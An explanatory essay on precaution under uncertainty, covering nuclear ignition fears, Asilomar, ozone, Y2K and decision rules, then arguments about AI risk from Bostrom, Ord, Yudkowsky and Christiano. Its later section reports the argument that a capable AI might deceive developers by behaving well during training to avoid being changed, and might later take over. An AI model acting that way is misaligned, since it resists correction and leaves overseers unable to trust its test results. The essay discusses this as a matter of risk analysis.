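Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation in 1946, after the first bombs had exploded. They found that energy losses always exceeded gains, though the ratio of losses to gains fell as the temperature rose. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the lowest ratio as about 1.6. Only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat the air enough to bring the ratio that low, according to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of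 Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

They were right, according to a 1979 study that Wellerstein describes on his blog, Restricted Data. It ruled out igniting the air or the oceans under any circumstances. The oceans would burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and were set off by a bomb of 20 million megatons. The original precaution had taken up some of a few physicists' time.

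The checking process was less reassuring, because wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the work and, as Ord points out, the scientists badly wanted the bomb to go ahead. The 1946 paper ended by calling further work "highly desirable". Ord also cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when American weapons scientists assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion. It added so much that the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted. An error of that size is bigger than the margin of 1.6, though that margin already rested on very pessimistic assumptions.

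Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions how any calculation could have produced such a number. The physicists had argued that known physics ruled out ignition. They could still have made a mistake, but they had no way to calculate the chance of that.

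### Precautions that people later loosened

Biologists in the 1970s had an easier problem, because they could start with low-risk experiments and see what happened. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying cancer genes or antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that all academic and industrial laboratories observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work under new rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and some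 experiments were ruled out altogether. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American biology, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976.

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard, also intervened. It threatened to ban the research and held public meetings twice a week through the autumn of 1976. It then adopted its own rules, which included laboratory inspections that the federal guidelines did not require. The city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, according to Issues in Science and Technology, so the extra rules evidently did not drive the research away.

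As experiments accumulated, nobody fell ill from them. The National Institutes of Health began relaxing the guidelines in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The precautions had delayed some work by about seven months and required several years of expensive containment for more. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its human insulin gene research to a British military laboratory because American rules required a level of security it could not get at home.

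Critics argue that the feared dangers proved exaggerated. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* recounts their further argument that the scientists partly wanted to keep Congress from writing stricter rules. Even if both points are true, they don't make the pause a mistake, because in 1974 nobody knew that the danger was small, and a short delay was a modest sacrifice for finding out. The rules were easy to loosen because the scientists who had asked for them also wanted to do the experiments.

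A voluntary pause depends on everyone agreeing to it. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos and that the first gene-edited babies had been born. Many scientists had called for a moratorium on such work, and Chinese regulations forbade it. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

American controls on encryption were much harder to undo. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. When academics invented a powerful new form of it in the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them. The government classed encryption products as munitions, and companies could not sell strong versions abroad unless they kept a spare key for the authorities.

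At first the NSA consulted academics and won some agreement. Then banks, shops and hospitals began to use the internet and needed encryption themselves. In 1996 a committee of the National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and within a few years the government had dropped most of its controls on it.

Vermeer thinks the controls probably limited the spread of strong encryption, but the people the NSA worried about most could still get it. American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors, and the government lost the trust of many engineers.

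The export controls were a precaution, but they also created security flaws that outlasted them by more than twenty years. To comply, engineers had built a deliberately weak setting into common internet software, and it stayed there after the rules had gone. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many websites and browsers into using it. In 2023 other researchers found a related weakness in radios that police and emergency services use.

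### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower air breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because it emerges from the reaction unchanged and can react again. Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light, so losing it means more skin cancer.

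The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. The ban was fairly easy because manufacturers had cheap alternatives. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

That May, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Governments had signed the Vienna Convention two months earlier. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list from AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, is therefore wrong to count the convention among the results of this discovery. Molina and Rowland had predicted a gradual thinning, and nobody had expected such a severe loss over Antarctica.

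In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists were still flying aircraft into the Antarctic ozone hole to find out what caused it, and they announced the strongest evidence that CFCs were responsible only after the signing. Governments acted on both a thirteen-year-old theory and a shocking measurement of ozone loss from two years earlier, before the serious harm to people that the theory predicted could occur. Later amendments turned the planned cut into a nearly complete ban.

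Acting early mattered because CFCs stay in the air for fifty to a hundred years. United Nations scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level only around 2066, even with the ban. Skin cancer can take decades to develop, so waiting for a clear rise in cases would have committed the world to many more years of damage.

In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing. In their simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated the worldwide cost of the Montreal Protocol at about $235 billion and the benefits at roughly twice that, not counting lives saved from skin cancer.

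The ozone problem was unusually easy to solve in some ways. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and they could profit from the substitutes. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them as well.

### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers often stored a year as two digits because memory was expensive, so a computer would read 2000 as 1900. If it worked out the age of someone born in 1940 by subtracting 40 from 00, it would get minus 40. The computer scientist Robert Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most organisations did little until the 1990s.

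By 1997, people could see the year 2000 computer problem for themselves. That year, a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its cash registers because the registers crashed when customers paid with credit cards that expired in 2000. Engineers could also set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. They knew the deadline to the second, whereas nobody knows exactly when the current switch to encryption that quantum computers cannot break must be finished.

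Estimates of the worldwide cost of repairing the Y2K bug run from about $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people immediately began to argue about whether the money was wasted.

Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy and South Korea, which had started late and spent much less, yet had few failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin noted that many small businesses and schools had done almost nothing and suffered little harm. He argued that waiting and fixing whatever broke would often have been cheaper.

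Defenders replied that the late starters relied less on computers and benefited from work done elsewhere, since an American company that repaired its software sold the repaired version in Italy too. They could also point to errors that had not been fixed in time. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the new year, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome test results. Staff did not discover the mistake until May.

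Both sides are partly right. Nobody seriously disputes that the fault was real or that banks and pension offices had to repair it, because tests showed their programs failing. But checking everything else as thoroughly probably wasted effort. Waiting for a failure is reasonable with a school's computer, which someone can repair on the first day of term, but much worse with a system like the Sheffield hospital's, where a wrong answer looked just like a right one.

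### What so few cases can show

Szilárd's case gets so much attention partly because it resembles early work on AI safety. In AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, the project looked for past efforts with six features that people have attributed to AI safety work:

- **Novelty:** the danger is unlike problems that people have seen before.
- **Low scientific concern:** well-qualified, credible scientists are not very worried.
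- **Complex prediction:** the forecast is complicated, more so than the basic physics of climate change.
- **Narrow solution:** the response would be of little use if the danger never came.
- **Little feedback:** people get one attempt, with few chances to see whether it is working.
- **Early action:** work begins at least fifteen years before the expected event.

AI Impacts found four cases that fitted its criteria fairly well: Szilárd's patent, his secrecy campaign, the letter to Roosevelt, and *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic war. The project did not judge whether they had succeeded.

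Four cases would be too few to show much even if all of them had failed. If such efforts succeeded 53% of the time, four in a row would still fail about once in twenty tries (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so four failures could not rule out a success rate of about half. The cases are also not independent, since all four concern the same weapon, three involve the same man, and Szilárd had read Wells's novel. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, but they study the same history and so do not add to the number of cases.

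AI Impacts points out that successes could be rare because early efforts usually fail or because people seldom make them, and that only frequent failure would justify pessimism. The little evidence available suggests that people seldom try. When Grace asked Wellerstein for other examples of useful preparation many years ahead, he could think only of people who had foreseen nuclear missiles and the hydrogen bomb but had done little about either except invest in the technology.

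The successful cases do not meet several of the six criteria. Scientists took the ozone theory seriously and could check it by measurement. The year 2000 problem was simple, and engineers could test each repair. Asilomar came only a year or two after the technique it addressed, and the field's leading scientists raised the alarm themselves. AI safety no longer meets all six criteria either, because a United Nations scientific panel has now reported on the risks, and in that respect ozone has become a closer precedent than Szilárd's patent.

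A successful precaution is also hard to recognise because nothing happens whether people prevented a disaster or were never in danger. Telling these apart requires evidence of what would have happened without the precaution. For thalidomide, the evidence came from West Germany, where the drug was on sale while the United States was still withholding approval. For ozone, it comes from chemistry and from the damage already done. Biologists learned how small the danger from recombinant DNA was by loosening the rules gradually and watching for illness.

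None of these methods would have worked for the ignition of the atmosphere. Even the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to discuss it if the air had burned. A comment on Restricted Data makes this point, citing a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom.

The historical record is also selective in the other direction, since it tends to leave out false alarms. Historians write about Szilárd because the bomb he feared turned out to be possible. If someone else in 1934 patented a weapon that could never work and begged the Admiralty to keep it secret, case studies probably omit both that person and the money or effort spent on the false alarm.

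In a 2009 study, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation beforehand, although each dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage.

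## Rules for acting before harm is proved, 1974 to 2007

The ozone negotiators and the biologists at Asilomar had to decide how much to do about a danger nobody had yet proved. From 1974, economists, philosophers and others looked for general rules for such decisions. They disagreed about a great deal, but their arguments depend less on how cautious people are than on whether people can undo a mistake and whether they can learn about the danger without first suffering it.

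### What it is worth to wait and learn

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land now or wait. Suppose a government is thinking of flooding a valley for a dam, and nobody knows how much people will come to value the valley. If the government waits a year, it can still build the dam, but once it floods the valley, it can't bring it back. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who expects to learn more has an extra reason to preserve the land, which a planner who ignores future learning will miss.

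Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists often call Arrow and Fisher's version "quasi-option value", because an older idea, also called option value, depended on people disliking risk. Theirs applies even to someone who cares only about the average result. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains that this value exists only where there is uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more. If nothing more can be learned, the decision will be just as uncertain later.

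An invented technology, with benefits and losses in arbitrary units, shows how much these things matter. Using it yields 10 in each of two periods, and there is a 10% chance that it is harmful. The example also assumes that:

- people receive the 10 in any period when they use the technology, even if it is harmful;
- if its use is irreversible and it is harmful, starting to use it in either period causes a loss of 250, even if people stop later;
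- if people can learn by waiting, they learn the truth between the two periods, at no cost, from something other than use, such as laboratory tests;
- if people can withdraw the technology, any harm appears in the first period and costs 30, and they stop before the second;
- a benefit in the second period counts as much as one in the first.

If using an irreversible technology now brings benefits of 20 and a 10% chance of losing 250, it is worth 20 − 0.1 × 250 = −5 on average. Waiting gives up the first 10 of those benefits but lets people learn whether the technology is safe. There is a 90% chance that it is safe and they gain the remaining 10, and a 10% chance that it is harmful and they don't use it. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

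If people can withdraw the technology, using it now brings 10 in the first period, a 90% chance of another 10 in the second, and a 10% chance of losing 30. Its expected value is 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 16.

Finally, suppose the technology is irreversible and waiting provides no new information. Starting in the second period is then worth 10 − 0.1 × 250 = −15, which is even worse than starting now. The best choice is never to use it, which is worth 0.

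| Situation | Use now | Wait one period | Never use | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, and waiting reveals the truth | −5 | 9 | 0 | Wait |
| Irreversible, and waiting teaches nothing | −5 | −15 | 0 | Never use |
| Withdrawable after a loss of 30, and waiting reveals the truth | 16 | 9 | 0 | Use now |

The chance of harm and people's attitude to risk are the same in every row, but the best choice is different in each because the rows differ in whether people can reverse the decision and where their knowledge comes from. Someone who decided to "be cautious" would still need to know which row they were in. In the last row, waiting loses 7 units and gains nothing. Trying the technology there is better than waiting as long as the recoverable loss is below 100.

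Arrow and Fisher's own point is easier to see if the chance of harm is 5%. Using the irreversible technology now is worth 20 − 0.05 × 250 = 7.5, so someone who compared using it now with never using it would go ahead. But waiting to learn whether it is harmful is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. A technology can therefore pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and still be worth delaying.

Real learning is rarely free or complete, and economists have since built richer models of this kind for AI. Precautions can also be irreversible. The OECD notes that policy costs can be impossible to recover, for example when the money is spent on equipment with only one use. If a government makes every power station install an expensive filter and the smoke turns out to be harmless, nobody gets the money back. Option value can therefore be a reason to delay a regulation as well as a technology.

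### Collingridge's dilemma

In the valley, people can learn while they leave the land alone, but with many technologies they learn mainly through use, and may then find the technology hard to give up. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People could easily change a technology early on, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

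Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that many authors cite this dilemma but few engage deeply with the rest of Collingridge's work. He wanted people to prefer technologies that they could correct cheaply and quickly, instead of relying on better forecasting. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". When nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs, so that people lose less if they have to abandon them. He also wanted societies to keep several technologies available instead of relying on one. In the worked example, following his advice would mean finding a version of the technology that costs 30 instead of 250 when it goes wrong.

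Collingridge studied prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle to find out which technologies are hard to correct. He identified four warning signs: a long time between decision and operation, large units, heavy capital spending, and dependence on specialised infrastructure. All four are visible at the design stage, before people know what harm a technology might do. This partly answers the early half of the dilemma, because people can avoid an inflexible design without predicting exactly how it will fail.

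Flexibility can cost money, though, because many small power stations may produce more expensive electricity than large ones. Collingridge thought planners tended to underestimate the benefits of flexibility because of what he called the "hedging circle". Planners expect demand for electricity to grow, so they build more large power stations just in case. Consumers respond to the extra supply by using more electricity, which makes the forecast appear to have been right.

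He also blamed competition and experts. Firms or countries that compete over one design try to improve it and stop looking for alternatives. Experts who dominate a field can protect their own mistakes. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the main authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure.

Collingridge's warning signs would have missed some of the worst cases. Spray cans are small, cheap and quick to replace, and Americans gave up the ones containing CFCs without much trouble, but nobody could take back the gas already in the air. His signs help in judging how hard it will be to stop using a technology, but they are much less useful for judging whether the harm will stop too. A technology belongs in the last row of the table only if it is possible to stop both its use and its harm.

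*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with how societies have managed risks. Risks that come from research, such as those addressed at Asilomar, have tended to be easier to manage than most. Societies have had more trouble when the danger depends on how people respond to an innovation, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined set of abilities. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions.

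### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Four days later the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote to a magazine to defend his view that avoiding all risk is the most dangerous policy. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argued that critics of nuclear power wanted to allow new things only with a guarantee against mistakes. Nobody can give that guarantee, and he thought the steam engine would certainly have failed such a test.

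His main argument was that "without error there is no learning". The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and they improve because people find their faults. With fewer trials, people find fewer faults and more remain. Trying to foresee every fault instead is expensive, because people can imagine far more harms than actually happen.

He called the alternative resilience, which he defined as the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur. Resilience depends on spare money, skills and technologies. A society that spends too much on preventing imagined dangers will have fewer of these resources when an unexpected danger arrives. Such a society also tends to respond to risk through a few large organisations, so their mistakes affect everyone.

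Wildavsky developed the argument in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes the method he favoured, in which many people make small ventures, some fail, and the rest learn from them. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, he also argued that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might lead people to replace it with one they know much less about.

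History partly supports his argument. Refrigerator makers adopted CFCs around 1930 because the gases they replaced were poisonous or flammable, and some of the substitutes for CFCs then caused problems of their own. The Comet also supports it, since De Havilland's own fatigue test had not revealed the fatal weakness.

But investigators then found that weakness in a water tank. People need errors to learn from, but they can sometimes arrange for the errors to happen where nobody gets hurt. Wildavsky's argument is therefore strongest when only real use will reveal a problem and the first losses are small. If the technology in the example can be withdrawn and people can learn about it only by using it, refusing to try it leaves them 16 worse off. If it is irreversible, they learn only after losing 250, when the lesson is no use to them.

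Wildavsky accepted this exception. In *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), he and Weiner imagined a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. People there, they wrote, would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky also recommended guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and relying on resilience for the rest. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate the energy industry, since a society that depends on one technology has little to fall back on. Collingridge agreed with him on that, although Wildavsky is usually quoted against regulation and Collingridge in favor of it.

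### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a lack of proof does not justify delaying action to prevent serious harm. The most quoted version comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. Under this version, governments may not use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective preventive measures where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment.

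This is a weak version because it rules out only one excuse. A government can follow it and still do nothing by arguing that the available measures cost too much. Even so, under the Rio wording, the committee that declined to recommend a ban on leaded petrol in 1926 would also have had to ask whether restricting the fuel was worth the cost, given Yandell Henderson's warning.

In 1998, around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread conference and wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, under the Wingspread version people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. This version also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

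American drug law had worked roughly like this since 1938. It kept thalidomide off the market, but approval rules may also have kept useful medicines from patients. Any patients who went without them were also in danger, and a rule against uncertain dangers ought to protect them too.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this problem into the best-known objection to the principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argued that strong versions are "literally paralyzing" because they forbid strict regulation, inaction and everything in between. Suppose a country bans nuclear power because of the risk of accidents and burns more coal instead. Coal smoke also threatens health, so a strong precautionary principle forbids both the reactors and the ban. In practice, people avoid paralysis by considering only one danger, usually the newer or more frightening one.

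This objection doesn't affect the Rio wording much, since a government can consider dangers on both sides before it decides what is cost-effective. Defenders of stronger versions can also limit which threats count. The philosopher David Resnik proposed that people take "reasonable measures" against threats that are plausible and serious. He considered a threat plausible if there were scientific arguments for it, for example that it resembled a past case or fit well with what was already known. Reasonable measures, in his view, are effective, worth their cost and in proportion to the threat.

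A limit like this is necessary because anyone with enough imagination can describe a catastrophe that a precaution might cause. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the principle for climate decisions, notes that scholars who otherwise disagree about the principle accept that a threat has to be a realistic possibility. But the principle doesn't settle what is realistic or reasonable, so people still have to argue about both.

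Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the principle to AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that it is now a general principle of international law and that states must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. The Rio wording alone would not establish that duty, since it concerns the environment and only removes an excuse for delay. They also rely on the right to life in human rights law, and they acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal content.

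### When to plan for the worst case

One way to make the principle more exact is to use maximin, a rule for choosing when people don't know the probabilities. Under this rule, they choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad.

Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, and the other yields 15 or 5. People following maximin choose the first, because its worst result is one unit better. If things go well 99% of the time, they give up an average of 14.9 for an average of 6.99.

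The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that people use maximin only under certain conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- **Unknown probabilities:** people can't tell how likely the outcomes are, or have only very unreliable estimates.
- **Little interest in further gains:** they care relatively little about doing better than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
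- **Unacceptable alternatives:** the options that maximin rejects could have outcomes that people cannot accept.
- **Realistic threats:** the outcomes under consideration are credible.

Gardiner called the result a "core" precautionary principle and thought it explained why people buy insurance. A homeowner may have little idea how likely a fire is, won't much miss the premium, and could not bear to lose the house.

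In the worked example, these conditions prevent a clear mistake. The worst result of using the withdrawable technology is −20, a benefit of 10 followed by a loss of 30, while the worst result of never using it is 0. A person who applied maximin without conditions would therefore refuse a trial that is worth 16 on average. Gardiner's version doesn't apply there, because the probability is known and people may well be able to accept a loss of 30.

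The conditions also answer one of Wildavsky's complaints. He thought it made no sense to assess a risk and then add extra caution, because the assessment already includes how bad the outcomes would be. That is a good objection when people have trustworthy probabilities, but without them they can't do the assessment.

The condition about further gains is probably the hardest to meet for a technology with large benefits. A healthy person might happily give up a possible medical advance to avoid a disaster, but someone with an incurable disease cares a lot about doing better than the guaranteed minimum. People can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the condition holds. Gardiner expected such disputes, and thought the argument over precautions against climate change was really about whether his conditions applied, such as which outcomes were unacceptable.

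*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's claim to have found the core of precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. Even if the paper is right, Gardiner's conditions can still be useful as a test for one particular rule.

Two rules can both sound cautious and still give opposite advice. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that seems to be dying. Adding a chemical, iron acetate, might save it but would certainly harm animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the chemical would save the lake, the lake would recover without it, or the lake will die either way. Suppose the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

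The worst result of adding the chemical is that the lake dies and the animals suffer as well, which counts as −17. The worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. Under another rule, minimax regret, people compare each result with what they could have had by choosing differently. If they add the chemical needlessly, they are worse off by 5. If they do nothing and the chemical would have worked, they are worse off by 7. To minimise their largest possible regret, they should add it.

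Hansson thought precaution meant avoiding the worst result, so he preferred maximin. Other writers preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. They disagree partly about whether failing to save a lake is as bad as poisoning it, which can't be settled by defining caution.

### Sunstein's principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm

Despite his own objection, Sunstein didn't think people should ignore worst cases, and in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he proposed two narrower principles. Under one of them, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. This turns Arrow and Fisher's idea into a rule for governments. In the worked example, people facing an irreversible technology should be willing to pay up to 9 for a test that reveals the truth, because without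 one the best they can do is never use the technology.

Sunstein's other principle is for catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gave three reasons for taking special precautions against the worst case. First, people sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss matters. Second, politicians delay precautions that impose burdens now for benefits that arrive much later, which fits the finding that American voters reward disaster relief but not preparation. Third, regulators sometimes cannot assign probabilities, so they cannot calculate an expected loss.

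Two of these reasons are about human failings, and they don't justify giving a catastrophe more weight than its size and probability deserve. A government that already calculated properly and acted on the result would not need special precautions for either reason. Only the lack of probabilities would remain, and *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* explains that this is one of two different grounds for focusing on the worst case. Better evidence would remove this ground but not the other, which is to give bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known.

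Sunstein included both principles in his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios*. A reviewer on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, agreed with his objection to the general precautionary principle but thought some of his replacements seemed ad hoc. This criticism has some merit, since a regulator still has to judge when a loss is large enough to count as a catastrophe and how much to spend to avoid it. But a regulator using the narrower principles at least asks questions that evidence can help answer, such as whether the harm would be permanent and whether research could reveal it in time.

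## The argument that some mistakes leave no second attempt, 2002 to 2026

Since 2002, several writers have argued that some mistakes with advanced AI would be permanent and that nobody could fully test for them beforehand. It is hard to deny that people must prevent any mistake that would take away their power to correct it. The dispute is over how much people can learn from smaller mistakes first, which depends on facts about AI.

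### Disasters without a track record

Bostrom called the reactive approach unworkable for existential risks and gave reasons to expect that societies would handle such risks badly. People learned to cope with poisonous food, car crashes and epidemics because these happened many times, and survivors could change rules or customs after each one. Nobody has lived through an existential catastrophe, so existing laws, moral norms and even ordinary fear, which developed in response to other dangers, may be poorly suited to one.

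Bostrom's other reason was that reducing an existential risk is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they helped pay for it. If a country with 4% of the world's people takes a costly precaution alone, it pays the full cost, but its citizens get only about 4% of the protection. Every country therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, even when all of them see the danger. Bostrom noted that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

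Toby Ord developed the point about experience in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Societies usually decide how much to spend on a danger by looking at the damage it has already done. Ord argued that an existential catastrophe can never have a useful precedent, because once one happens, humanity has lost its future. The absence of past catastrophes is therefore weak evidence of safety. It also makes the risk very hard to estimate, since estimates of one in ten and one in ten thousand are both consistent with the same history.

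Both philosophers were writing about the disaster itself, but people can still learn from events that fall short of it. Nobody has fought an all-out nuclear war, yet the United States and the Soviet Union learned during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 how slowly their messages travelled, and the next year they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow.

### No agreed signal to act

Some people accept that preparation is necessary but want to wait until dangerous AI is clearly close. Yudkowsky argued against this plan in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can.

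He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students answered a questionnaire while the room gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time, and five out of eight groups of three ordinary students never reported the smoke. Each student looked around, saw calm faces, and tried to look calm too.

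In Yudkowsky's view, these students mostly feared looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He predicted that AI would give many warning signs but no clear alarm, because people can explain away each advance. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew in 1903. Surveys were not much help either, because the answers depended on the wording. AI researchers asked when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every *occupation* said 121 years, while those asked about every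 *task* said 44 years.

Another of his examples supports his argument less well. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first one. But Szilárd recalled that when Fermi put the chance at 10%, the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that this was not a remote possibility if they might die of it. Szilárd was already acting on those odds. People who weigh a chance by what is at stake don't need an alarm, though a government that needs broad agreement before it acts may well need one.

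"So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period," Yudkowsky wrote. That is a forecast of how people will react, and it could be wrong. The 1985 measurements of the Antarctic ozone hole came close to being an alarm, and governments agreed to cut CFCs a little over two years later. One reader commented on the essay that people leave a building when the alarm sounds because they have practised since childhood. Governments could likewise prepare by agreeing now on what they will do if AI reaches a particular ability.

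### The first critical try

Yudkowsky made the argument about second attempts most fully in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can safely train and test only systems that are too weak to kill everyone.
2. At some point somebody will run a system that is strong enough to do so.
3. If that system is misaligned, everyone dies and nobody can use the lesson.
4. So whatever developers learned from weak systems has to work the first time on a strong one, in conditions where nobody has tested it.

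He called the moment in the second step the "first critical try". He wrote that people "can gather all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, including from their failures, but he doubted that enough of it would carry over.

One reason for Yudkowsky's doubt was that a capable system might deceive its developers by behaving well during training, because it understands that they would otherwise change it. Once a system can do that, good test results stop being reliable evidence about anything else. He guessed that, without other information, people should expect that about half of the problems that arise as systems get stronger will first appear when a system can already hide them. Some might never appear in a safe test, because a test that gave a system a real chance to take over would not be safe.

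Researchers could try to produce these problems early, in weak systems. He wrote that this would be enough only if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked later.

He also thought there was a time limit. He estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, so one careful company could not solve the problem by holding back. He thought AI combined this deadline with having only one try, and that either constraint would be frightening on its own.

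Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated the fourth step in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. Suppose you want to know whether your co-worker Bob would make a good dictator, so you first make him pretend dictator of a town. You would learn little from his good behavior, because the townspeople could still beat him up. If you instead tricked a weak AI into believing that it had real power, you would be testing an AI that is easy to fool, unlike the one you are worried about.

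They also compared AI research to physics before Einstein. Newton's laws had passed a great many tests, but anyone using them to steer a spacecraft at close to the speed of light would have missed the target. The only signs of a problem were small oddities, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

The comparison with Bob explains why a test without real power is incomplete, but it makes AI look harder to study than it is. Developers can run the same AI in thousands of different situations, alter it, and examine parts of its inner workings, which nobody can do to Bob. People also sometimes succeed the first time. The first crewed Moon landing worked in July 1969, two months after Apollo 10 rehearsed nearly everything except the landing. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that engineers can succeed the first time when they understand their machines very well, but argue that AI researchers don't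 understand AI that well.

They don't ask for certainty either. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers no, and says that society should take justified risks. It compares AI to a car speeding towards a cliff, not one with faulty seat belts. Accepting justified risks makes their position more reasonable but harder to establish, because they need evidence that disaster is likely. A reviewer in Lawfare thought the book left three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

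### Christiano's reply

The best-known reply, Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), is about the third of those questions. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers.

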